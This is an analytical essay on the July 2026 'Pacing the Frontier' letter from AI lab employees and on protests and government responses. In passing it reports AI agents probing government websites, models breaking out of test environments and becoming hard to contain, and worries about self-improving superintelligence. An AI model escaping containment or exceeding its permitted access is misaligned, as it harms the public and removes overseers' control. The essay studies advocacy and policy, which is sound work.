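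The total reached 1,171 in a copy of the site from the next day, and 1,224 when Zvi Mowshowitz covered the letter that same day. By 2 August it was 1,324, the figure Willison gives. The list grew by only 190 names, or about 17 per cent, in the five days after publication. If many employees had been waiting for a thousand colleagues to sign first, the increase should have been larger. Perhaps the organisers had already reached most of those willing to sign.

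The executives on the list include Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival, Safe Superintelligence. Altman and Hassabis were not on the list on 28 July. Mowshowitz thought Musk's xAI was the only leading lab conspicuously absent.

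### What share of employees signed

Andrew Trask, founder of OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy in AI, estimated the share of each company's employees who had signed the letter by the evening of 28 July. Thezvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatories | Employees according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
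| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, and his totals are close to those in the saved list. The employee counts are less reliable because they come from LinkedIn, where people describe their own jobs. They can include contractors and former employees, and miss employees who have no profile. If Anthropic had 20 per cent more staff than LinkedIn shows, its share would be about 8 per cent, and if it had 20 per cent fewer, about 12 per cent.

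Such errors are unlikely to change the order of the top two. OpenAI's share would equal Anthropic's only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. The Google estimate is much weaker. Its signatories include people outside DeepMind, such as a security officer at Google Cloud, so the share for DeepMind alone cannot be worked out from these numbers. The share for the whole company is below 0.2 per cent, since Google employs well over 100,000 people.

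None of these shares measures opinion inside a lab. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about her manager's reaction, or never received an invitation. Mowshowitz believes the organisers concentrated on senior people and that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known researchers signed. If so, the list is more informative about the people with the best view of the technology and less so about everyone else.

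### Nanda's estimate

In his September 2025 debate with Nate Soares, Neel Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, asked governments to shut down every lab, including their own. Ten months later, more than 1,300 people, including Nanda, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

His estimate was about a plea for everyone to stop, while the letter is a request for tools that governments might never use, so the letter does not show that he was wrong by a factor of 26. He said he signed because slowing down may be necessary and needs preparation, so having the option was "obviously good", which is consistent with what he believed in 2025. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

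The signatories' comments are a better guide to how many hold stronger opinions. In the copy from 28 July, 70 people had commented. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". But only a handful wrote anything that strong. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer at Google warned that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. The letter therefore doesn't test Nanda's estimate, which would require asking employees to sign the stronger request.

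### What the signatures are worth as evidence

A thousand signatures are a thousand pieces of evidence only if the signatories made up their minds separately. In the earlier illustration, an insider with her employer's approval raised a listener's estimate from 20 to 33 per cent. Ten such insiders who each reached their conclusion independently would raise it to 99.6 per cent. If all ten had signed because of the same memo, the estimate should stay at 33 per cent. If they fell into three groups, each with its own separate reason, it should rise to 67 per cent.

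Lab employees had many of the same reasons for signing, and the Hugging Face break-in had given them a new one a week before the letter came out. A reader therefore learns more from the number of distinct reasons than from the number of signatures.

Some of the comments give such reasons. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had greatly sped up progress. His colleague Alex Cloud said he had stopped writing his own code within the past year. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, described safety teams having to "sprint" every few months to prevent new risks. At Meta, Dawn Song cited tests showing that AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. METR's investigation that autumn supported what Joseph and Cloud had reported about acceleration.

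Many other comments contain arguments that any thoughtful outsider could have made. One signatory compared pacing to seat belts and speed limits, and another pointed to the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

The signatories also answered a different question from the one most listeners care about, which is whether a slowdown is warranted now. An employee who thinks the world should always have an emergency brake would sign whatever the answer, so her signature is no evidence for or against a slowdown now. It is evidence for more modest claims, such as that people at the labs take a sudden acceleration seriously and don't believe their companies could handle it alone.

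### A cheap signature

Most employees risked little by signing. Axios reported that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, so its staff were largely repeating company policy. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter after it came out. Anthropic described it as a petition signed by its chief executive, and OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI's advance.

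Anthropic employees might even have felt pressure to sign because Amodei's name was near the top. But about nine in ten apparently didn't sign, so an employee who refused can hardly have stood out.

Meta declined to comment on the letter when Gold asked. On the day of publication, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports both remarks. A Meta engineer who signed that week was openly disagreeing with her chief executive, so each of the 62 Meta signatures probably deserves more weight than one from Anthropic.

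Adding a critical comment was also riskier for an employee than signing alone. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Listeners should take particular notice of people like him, who went further than the letter required.

Another sign that speaking had become easier is that more than three quarters of the 2026 signatories, across all companies, gave their names, whereas all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter withheld theirs. Still, 267 people signed the 2026 letter anonymously, even though its request was mild and two of the largest labs had endorsed it. That suggests some fear remained, though people also have other reasons to keep their names off the internet.

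### Hidden opinions or new ones?

Observers who follow the labs closely had not expected so much support. Mowshowitz said the letter noticeably increased his hope that humanity will survive, partly because it showed that so many people would sign such a letter. Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimates of how likely people are to choose a sensible course. Kuran's theory predicts this kind of surprise when many people have been hiding the same opinion.

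The rise in public support could be explained just as well by employees changing their minds. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating models at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". Both were describing new views rather than ones they had long kept secret. Distinguishing the two explanations would require confidential surveys of lab employees from before and after the summer of 2026. If private support had barely changed while public support soared, Kuran's explanation would look right.

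The letter made employees' agreement visible. John Schulman signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, went further, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs can see that all the others think "we need to slow this down".

But the signatories said only that they might need to be able to slow down. A joint statement makes just its own text common knowledge, so an engineer at OpenAI who reads the list learns that everyone on it would like that option, but she still doesn't know how many of them share Klingner's opinion.

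### Milder words and more names

Soares thought the letter was "decent by the standards of 2024" but far too soft, and commented on it clause by clause. Mowshowitz includes these comments, with his replies, in his thezvi post on the letter.

He objected first to the statement that a better future "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed by a statement that better commutes were not guaranteed. Mowshowitz agreed that the "not guaranteed" sentence was the weakest in the letter and was sad about it.

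Soares also complained that the phrase "emerging risks" meant different things to different people. He suspected that the public would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signatories had in mind machines that outcompete humanity. He doubted that better security or oversight would help against a superintelligence that improves itself. He would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. He thought they could have used this stronger verb because "may" already kept the claim cautious.

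Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought that "stop" would have driven away many signatories. He believed the letter was about as strong as it could be without losing names or the companies' endorsement. The letter used "pace" instead of "pause" and asked for preparation instead of action, so people could sign even if they doubted it was time to act. He accepted that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose".

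The comments support his point about the names. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who does not want AI development to stop, called it the first letter of its kind that she found "meaningfully reasonable". Her colleague Joseph Krisciunas said he was conflicted about endorsing it because he feared regulatory capture and did not trust governments with such powerful technology. Dean Ball had criticised the 2025 statement on superintelligence because nobody had explained how a moratorium would work, but he signed the new letter, and by July 2026 he was working at OpenAI. The new letter didn't explain how pacing would work either, but its signatories were asking for someone to find out.

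Soares's objection is stronger on common knowledge. If half the signatories mean one thing by "emerging risks" and half mean another, readers can be sure only of the milder meaning. The vague phrase therefore brought in more signatories, but readers learned less about what each one believed. The word "international" had a similar effect. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China, which he believed was willing to cooperate on safety, while Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its edge. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, and the signatories had no common answer.

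Organisers of a future letter could avoid part of this trade-off by offering several statements of increasing strength and publishing how many people signed each one. The first might ask for tools, the second for a slowdown as soon as other labs agree, and the third for a halt. Mowshowitz's reluctant signatories could sign only the first, and legislators would learn how many insiders support a halt. Companies would be less likely to endorse such a letter, and some employees would sign a weaker statement than they believe in because their managers could see their choice. Even so, legislators would learn far more about what insiders want than they can from 1,300 signatures on a single cautious statement.

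### Letters to employers

*Pacing the Frontier* was a request to the US government. Technology workers have more often pressured their own managers, with mixed results.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The letter worked because the board could meet the demands on its own, and because the company would have been worth very little without the employees who signed.

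It is weaker evidence of courage. Altman's removal had put a lucrative sale of employees' shares at risk, so signing was in their financial interest. When more than nine in ten colleagues have signed, the few who haven't are easy to notice, so some people probably signed to avoid standing out, as the employee with a threshold of 99 might.

Google's staff had a harder task in 2018, when the company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned in protest. That June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons.

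The share of Google employees who signed was about half of Anthropic's share in 2026, so a letter can change a company's conduct without a majority. But the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. The employees influenced what Google did for several years but did not have much effect on what the government did.

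The third case is *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter signed by hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees in February 2026. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the signers asked their own leaders to insist on the same limits. They argued that the government was relying on each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while employees didn't know where the others stood. They were trying to create common knowledge across rival companies, as Schulman and Klingner hoped to do five months later.

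The government moved to cut Anthropic off anyway, and on the same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its agreement preserved the limits, but critics doubted this. The letter may have made OpenAI more careful to claim that it had kept the limits, but it did not stop OpenAI from taking the business that Anthropic had lost.

### Managers or governments

A reader of thezvi's post doubted that *Pacing the Frontier* would achieve much. He thought employees' letters work when they pressure managers, as in November 2023, and that Washington was unlikely to hand important decisions about a military technology to international bodies. He compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons, who he said had little political influence. That is a little too pessimistic, given what those physicists achieved in Congress after the war.

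Another reader, who occasionally talks to policymakers, disagreed. He wrote that officials know they are poor judges of which technical issues are important, so credible public statements give them "cover" to act. This would explain why Congressman Ted Lieu quickly connected the letter with a bill for an AI kill switch, though cover helps only officials who already want to do something.

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the signatories were asking the wrong people. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. The race between the two labs is part of the answer, and an engineer can't stop anything by herself. But the objection is fairer when aimed at Amodei and the other executives, who had less need of a letter to the government because they could already take some steps towards a slowdown themselves.

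Employees have much more leverage over those executives than over a government. A lab needs its researchers, and they can leave for a rival, while a senator loses a few hundred votes at most. Yet nobody who signed *Pacing the Frontier* threatened to do anything if Washington refused, and since the labs had endorsed the request, managers had nothing to concede. Employees who want a slowdown might achieve more by asking their employer for things it can do alone, such as lobbying for a binding law or publishing how much of its research AI now performs. Similarly, Schulman said in his comment that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

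Lab employees may not have this leverage for long. Mowshowitz expects them to lose it over time, and the AI progress that frightened many of them into signing is a good reason to agree. By June, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code. OpenAI's board could not have run the company in 2023 without the staff who threatened to leave, but a future board might be able to do without such staff if models take over most of the research.

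## How inside and outside advocacy help or hinder each other

Employees who expect to lose their leverage over managers have good reason to look for allies outside the labs, and some already have them. Allwork.Space names two non-profits as supporters of the July letter. One of them, Encode AI, had earlier co-sponsored SB 53, the California law that protects some lab employees who report dangers. Campaigners had also been marching on the labs' offices since March 2026, demanding much more than the letter did.

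### Who can do what

Insiders can provide evidence from unreleased models, speak with the standing of people who build the technology, and put pressure on managers who need them. Lovely (2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe a case of such pressure in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*.

Outsiders are better placed to show public demand. Online creators with more than 300 million subscribers are promoting a pledge for "a global slowdown through international agreements". According to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the campaign's website, the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators present themselves as joining "a chorus of experts", so even a campaign with this large an audience relies partly on the authority of people who know the technology.

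Outsiders can also draft laws and give employees legal help. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group behind the "Right to Warn" letter without charge in 2024. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes outsiders helping workers organise. A group called What We Will advises tech workers who have never run a campaign, and a Meta employee in London teamed up with an established union. More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company collecting data from their computers to train AI, and Meta then let staff pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time.

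That was a small concession on working conditions, and a slowdown is a much larger request. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' campaigns at Columbia University, told Bansal that employees who protested over social issues in the 2010s mostly met with retaliation or silence. Their experience is a reason not to rely on staff pressure alone.

Finally, outsiders can ask for things that an employee hardly could. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing superintelligence. An engineer who supported the proposal would be threatening her own colleagues with prison.

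### Elmore's case for outside pressure

Holly Elmore founded and runs PauseAI US. According to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs*, the group wants a pause on "the development of the most dangerous AI systems" until their builders can prove they are safe. In 2023 Elmore argued that people who worried about AI were playing only the inside game, her term for doing technical research, advising officials and taking jobs at labs. She said they neglected the outside game of protests, petitions and public campaigns, and she thought each made the other more effective.

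Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat, could celebrate when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a start-up making them, while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Elmore argued that a company makes voluntary concessions more readily when refusing would be worse for it, and she expected the same of AI labs. If the labs needed evaluators to calm the public, she thought, evaluators would no longer have to worry about losing access to models.

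Suppose, to use invented figures, that letting in outside evaluators would cost a lab $10 million in staff time and delays. If refusing costs nothing, the lab refuses. If campaigners have an even chance of organising a boycott that would cost a refusing lab $30 million, refusing costs $15 million on average, so the lab lets the evaluators in. But if the campaigners would boycott the lab anyway, because they want it to stop training altogether, letting the evaluators in saves it nothing, and it refuses. Groups that want an indefinite pause therefore have to decide whether they would drop a boycott in return for smaller concessions.

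Elmore also wanted to shift the burden of proof from critics to companies. Critics have to prove that AI is dangerous if officials take the race between labs as normal. A demand to stop makes it the companies' job to prove that AI is safe, and makes licences and inspections look modest by comparison. She thought ordinary people understood this demand more easily than they understood safety researchers at labs, since it seems odd to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect people from it, and some people conclude that the researchers are insincere.

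Elmore's argument depends on public support for a pause being real and lasting. She cited a 2023 YouGov poll in which 58 to 61 per cent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording, and a replication that found 51 per cent. But people can support a pause in a poll without caring enough to change their vote. Her argument also depends on legislators being able to turn a simple demand into a sensible law, and she accepted that a poor law might backfire. If a government capped computing power while researchers kept improving their algorithms, the first large training run after the cap was lifted could produce a sudden jump in capability. She thought regulators could reduce this danger by raising the cap in scheduled steps.

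She worried most that AI could become a party issue. She imagined Donald Trump adopting "Pause AI" as a slogan and his opponents embracing the race in response. By late 2026 the parties were starting to divide the other way. Trump had rejected a slowdown, and many of the loudest calls for one came from Democrats, though the Republican senator Josh Hawley had also called for investigations.

### The case for quiet influence

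Supporters of quiet influence, such as Neel Nanda, base their case on how much labs decide for themselves. Managers choose which tests to run, how closely to watch a model and when to stop using it, and current law leaves most of these decisions to them. Quiet influence therefore matters a lot if managers listen to trusted colleagues and those colleagues still object when an important decision comes.

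Some of its supporters also assume that noisy outsiders make the work harder. Elmore often heard that labs would stop cooperating with people who cared about safety if protesters annoyed them, and that clumsy newcomers would spoil relationships in Washington. The first fear looks exaggerated so far. METR examined internal models at four labs in early 2026, and Anthropic gave METR's researchers much wider access that October, after months of protests. The access in early 2026 suggests that cooperation can achieve a good deal without a large public campaign.

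Quiet influence can be insecure, though. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations until it fired them. OpenAI disputes their account, but whoever is right, a company can stop tolerating such work overnight, a risk that Elmore avoids by working outside the labs.

The three researchers' letter also gives an example of an insider's quiet influence. They credit Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing", which became the central word of the July petition that, by their count, 394 OpenAI employees signed. Her colleagues might have been slower to adopt the word if an outsider had coined it.

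### What radicals do for moderates

Elmore claims that a strong demand makes a mild one look reasonable. This would be an example of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing helps or harms support for its moderate wing.

The sociologist Herbert Haines studied how radical activists affected moderate ones in the American civil rights movement. In a 1984 paper, he traced the money that seven civil rights organisations received from outside supporters between 1957 and 1970. As some activists became more militant and riots spread through cities, donors gave much more to moderate groups such as the National Urban League. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which became more radical, lost much of its outside support. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. But the moderates might have raised more even without the radicals, because civil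 rights was becoming a national priority.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, while the description of another group in the same movement varied. The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics such as property destruction. The contrast made the moderate group seem less radical, and participants identified with it more. Giving the other group a radical agenda did not increase support for the moderate group.

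In a 2024 study, Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased were also more likely to warm to Friends of the Earth. But the rise was small, and other news could have contributed to it. The researchers also found no matching increase in support for climate policies.

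However, in six experiments that Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in a 2020 paper, extreme protests such as blocking traffic or damaging property tended to reduce support for the movement behind them. A moderate group could therefore become more popular while the movement as a whole persuaded fewer people.

Elmore and Nate Soares both want people to make stronger demands, but in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, moderates benefited from radical tactics rather than radical demands. If this carries over to AI, a group that blocks a lab's doors might make the July signatories look reasonable, while a polite letter calling for a ban might not. The experiments did not test Elmore's bargaining argument, however, because the participants were members of the public with nothing to concede.

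AI also differs from those causes in who the moderates are. Most people would see Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil as parts of one movement, but they may see an Anthropic engineer as part of the industry that protesters oppose. Researchers could test this by showing each person the July letter alone, with a report of a peaceful march, or with a report of a blockade.

Radicals seem most likely to help when an audience can easily tell them from moderates and the moderates are asking for something that officials or managers could grant immediately. They are most likely to do harm when the audience blames the whole movement for their actions, or when those actions frighten people. If a protester injured a lab employee, for example, the lab could cite security as a reason to restrict all contact between staff and outside safety groups, and many employees would agree.

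### Where the partnership fails

A mild request from insiders could displace a stronger one from outsiders. Suppose a congressional committee is about to vote on a bill that would make labs halt training after a serious escape. A member who dislikes the bill proposes funding research into pacing tools instead, and notes that more than a thousand lab employees asked for that research. The bill fails, even though many of those employees would have supported it.

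So far, the employees' open letter has mostly not become an excuse for doing less, and demands for a pause became more common that autumn. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, complains that many opponents of the letter began by ignoring its distinction between preparing for a slowdown and starting one. People who mistake a mild letter for a strong one are unlikely to use it in that way.

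Outsiders' attacks on a lab can unite employees in its defense. Nearly a thousand people signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, a letter in which Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers were defending a safety rule, which campaigners would probably welcome, but the same loyalty could lead employees to defend a reckless decision.

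Campaigners sometimes risk making lab employees defensive. At a march on 11 July, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads the protest group Stop the AI Race, led chants of expletives against Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. More than a thousand lab employees nevertheless signed the July letter 17 days later. Perhaps they did not take insults to their chief executives personally. Trazzi has also told the Los Angeles Times that the companies are not "evil", which gives employees less reason to be defensive. *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, likewise separates distrust of the industry's leaders from the warnings about AI's dangers.

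Insiders may also absorb the company's point of view. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* quotes Jacob Coxon describing Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, employees who joined to make the race safer now use its dangers as a reason to win it. This is one former employee's impression, and Mills found colleagues who had not absorbed the company's view. Some insiders wanted companies to stop training new models entirely, and several lab employees thought their executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were.

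A company can try to absorb outside critics too, by giving them positions. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its non-profit board. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that Christiano said the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. So he had not softened his opinion when he arrived, and a useful check would be whether he still says such things after a year.

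The remaining danger is that each side waits for the other to act. After Mills published her article in November, the Texas congressman Greg Casar wrote that Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees". But her sources had spoken anonymously, and Congress had not passed the whistleblower bill that might persuade them to testify. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also quotes Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave action until the following year. Employees could reasonably reply that they have been waiting for Congress to act.

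KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Max Blair, an organiser of a September rally, welcomed "some pushes from politicians and the labs CEOs themselves" but thought they would need a groundswell of public support. That support may never come if people assume that the chief executives are now dealing with the problem.

### The 2026 protests

Stop the AI Race demands only that every major lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. Nearly 200 people marched for this in San Francisco in March. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) puts the July crowd at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gives a lower figure in its title. One marcher, Aleesa Carbo, was a fellow in a training programme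 whose graduates often join labs such as Anthropic, so some of the protesters may soon work at the labs themselves.

The demand fits the labs' prisoner's dilemma because an executive who accepts it gives up nothing unless all his rivals join in, so he can't refuse by saying that his company would fall behind. Trazzi's group points out that in January, when a journalist asked Demis Hassabis about a collective pause, he answered "I think so." In September, Altman assured his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals, which is close to what the marchers wanted. But he did so in the week Coxon resigned, and anyone who thinks about the race for long may reach the same position without hearing a protester.

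The July protests continued daily at Anthropic's headquarters. On 17 September, dozens of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters past Anthropic's offices to City Hall (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). They asked for a global treaty, urged the city to declare an AI state of emergency and called on lab employees to quit. The small turnout so soon after Coxon's resignation suggests that online attention alone does not bring large numbers of people to protests.

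KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes a nationwide protest in October that called on Congress for both a freeze and new regulation. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers and local residents protested together at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, during its stock-market debut. In New York that day, police arrested at least four people who had tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq building. Those protesters were worried about pension funds, surveillance and military uses of AI, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). Observers could easily have taken the two protests for one movement, although regulating pension funds well would not slow AI down.

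### What companies and governments did

Anthropic had raised the July letter's idea in June, as Metz and Ghaffary point out in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have caused the letter, though the timing suggests it did. The break-in and the non-profits' organising probably both added signatures. Fortune (2026) reports that David Krueger, who founded the AI non-profit Evitable, guessed that many felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

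The labs' own pauses are more clearly connected to security failures. Axios reports that Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The Associated Press reports that the company paused training of its latest models again in September, after agents probed government websites. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a recent model, and a spokesperson told Mills that this was to allow for more security. Employees at several labs were urging a pause in September, so they may have influenced the later decisions, but no company has credited protesters.

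Protesters marched on Google DeepMind's offices too, and many Google employees signed the July letter. Yet Google does not appear to have disclosed a comparable break-in or paused its training. This suggests that security failures mattered more than pressure from staff or protesters. But three companies are too few to prove it, and Anthropic's leaders had favoured the option of a pause before the summer.

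It may also be a mistake to look for one cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab would never pause without a break-in or staff pressure, but would have a 20 per cent chance of pausing after a break-in alone, 10 per cent after staff pressure alone, and 60 per cent after both. Without the staff pressure, the chance would fall from 60 to 20 per cent, so the pressure seems to account for 40 percentage points. Without the break-in, it would fall from 60 to 10 per cent, so the break-in seems to account for 50. These add up to 90, more than the 60 they produce together, because each works mainly by making the other more effective. The causes of real events are harder to separate, because a break-in also creates staff pressure and brings protesters onto the streets.

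President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September shows how little all three achieved against other interests. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and officials feared that slowing down would give China the lead. Altman had already discussed the need to slow development with the White House in July, so a lack of access to insiders does not explain Trump's decision.

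On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. The security failures had created a need to respond, and Amodei's September essay had popularised the idea of outside evaluators, so incidents and inside advocacy plausibly shaped the accord. Outside pressure may have contributed by making inaction awkward. The companies also had their own reason to sign, since a voluntary promise can make a binding law seem less urgent.

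The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents, CBS News reported. Such a channel is an obvious response to models that break out of tests, and the July signatories had asked for an international effort. But the two presidents reached the agreement at a summit that also covered trade and military matters, and either government could have wanted it for diplomatic reasons. The channel also falls far short of the treaty limiting AI that protesters had demanded.

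Legislators' responses are easier to trace because legislators usually say what prompted them. Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, spoke of "a wake-up call to the Congress" in The Irish Times' report on the reaction to Coxon's resignation, and proposed a new AI regulatory agency. In October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks that gave people who had recently left the labs a public place to testify. They supplied much of the testimony, alongside witnesses from the labs.

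The November statements by Casar and Schatz directly followed Mills's article, so inside pressure is their most plausible immediate cause. But her sources were describing models that had become hard to contain, and years of campaigning had made that danger familiar to legislators. The two Democrats risked little by demanding action from a Republican-led Congress, and they will have a better chance to act when their party takes control in January 2027.
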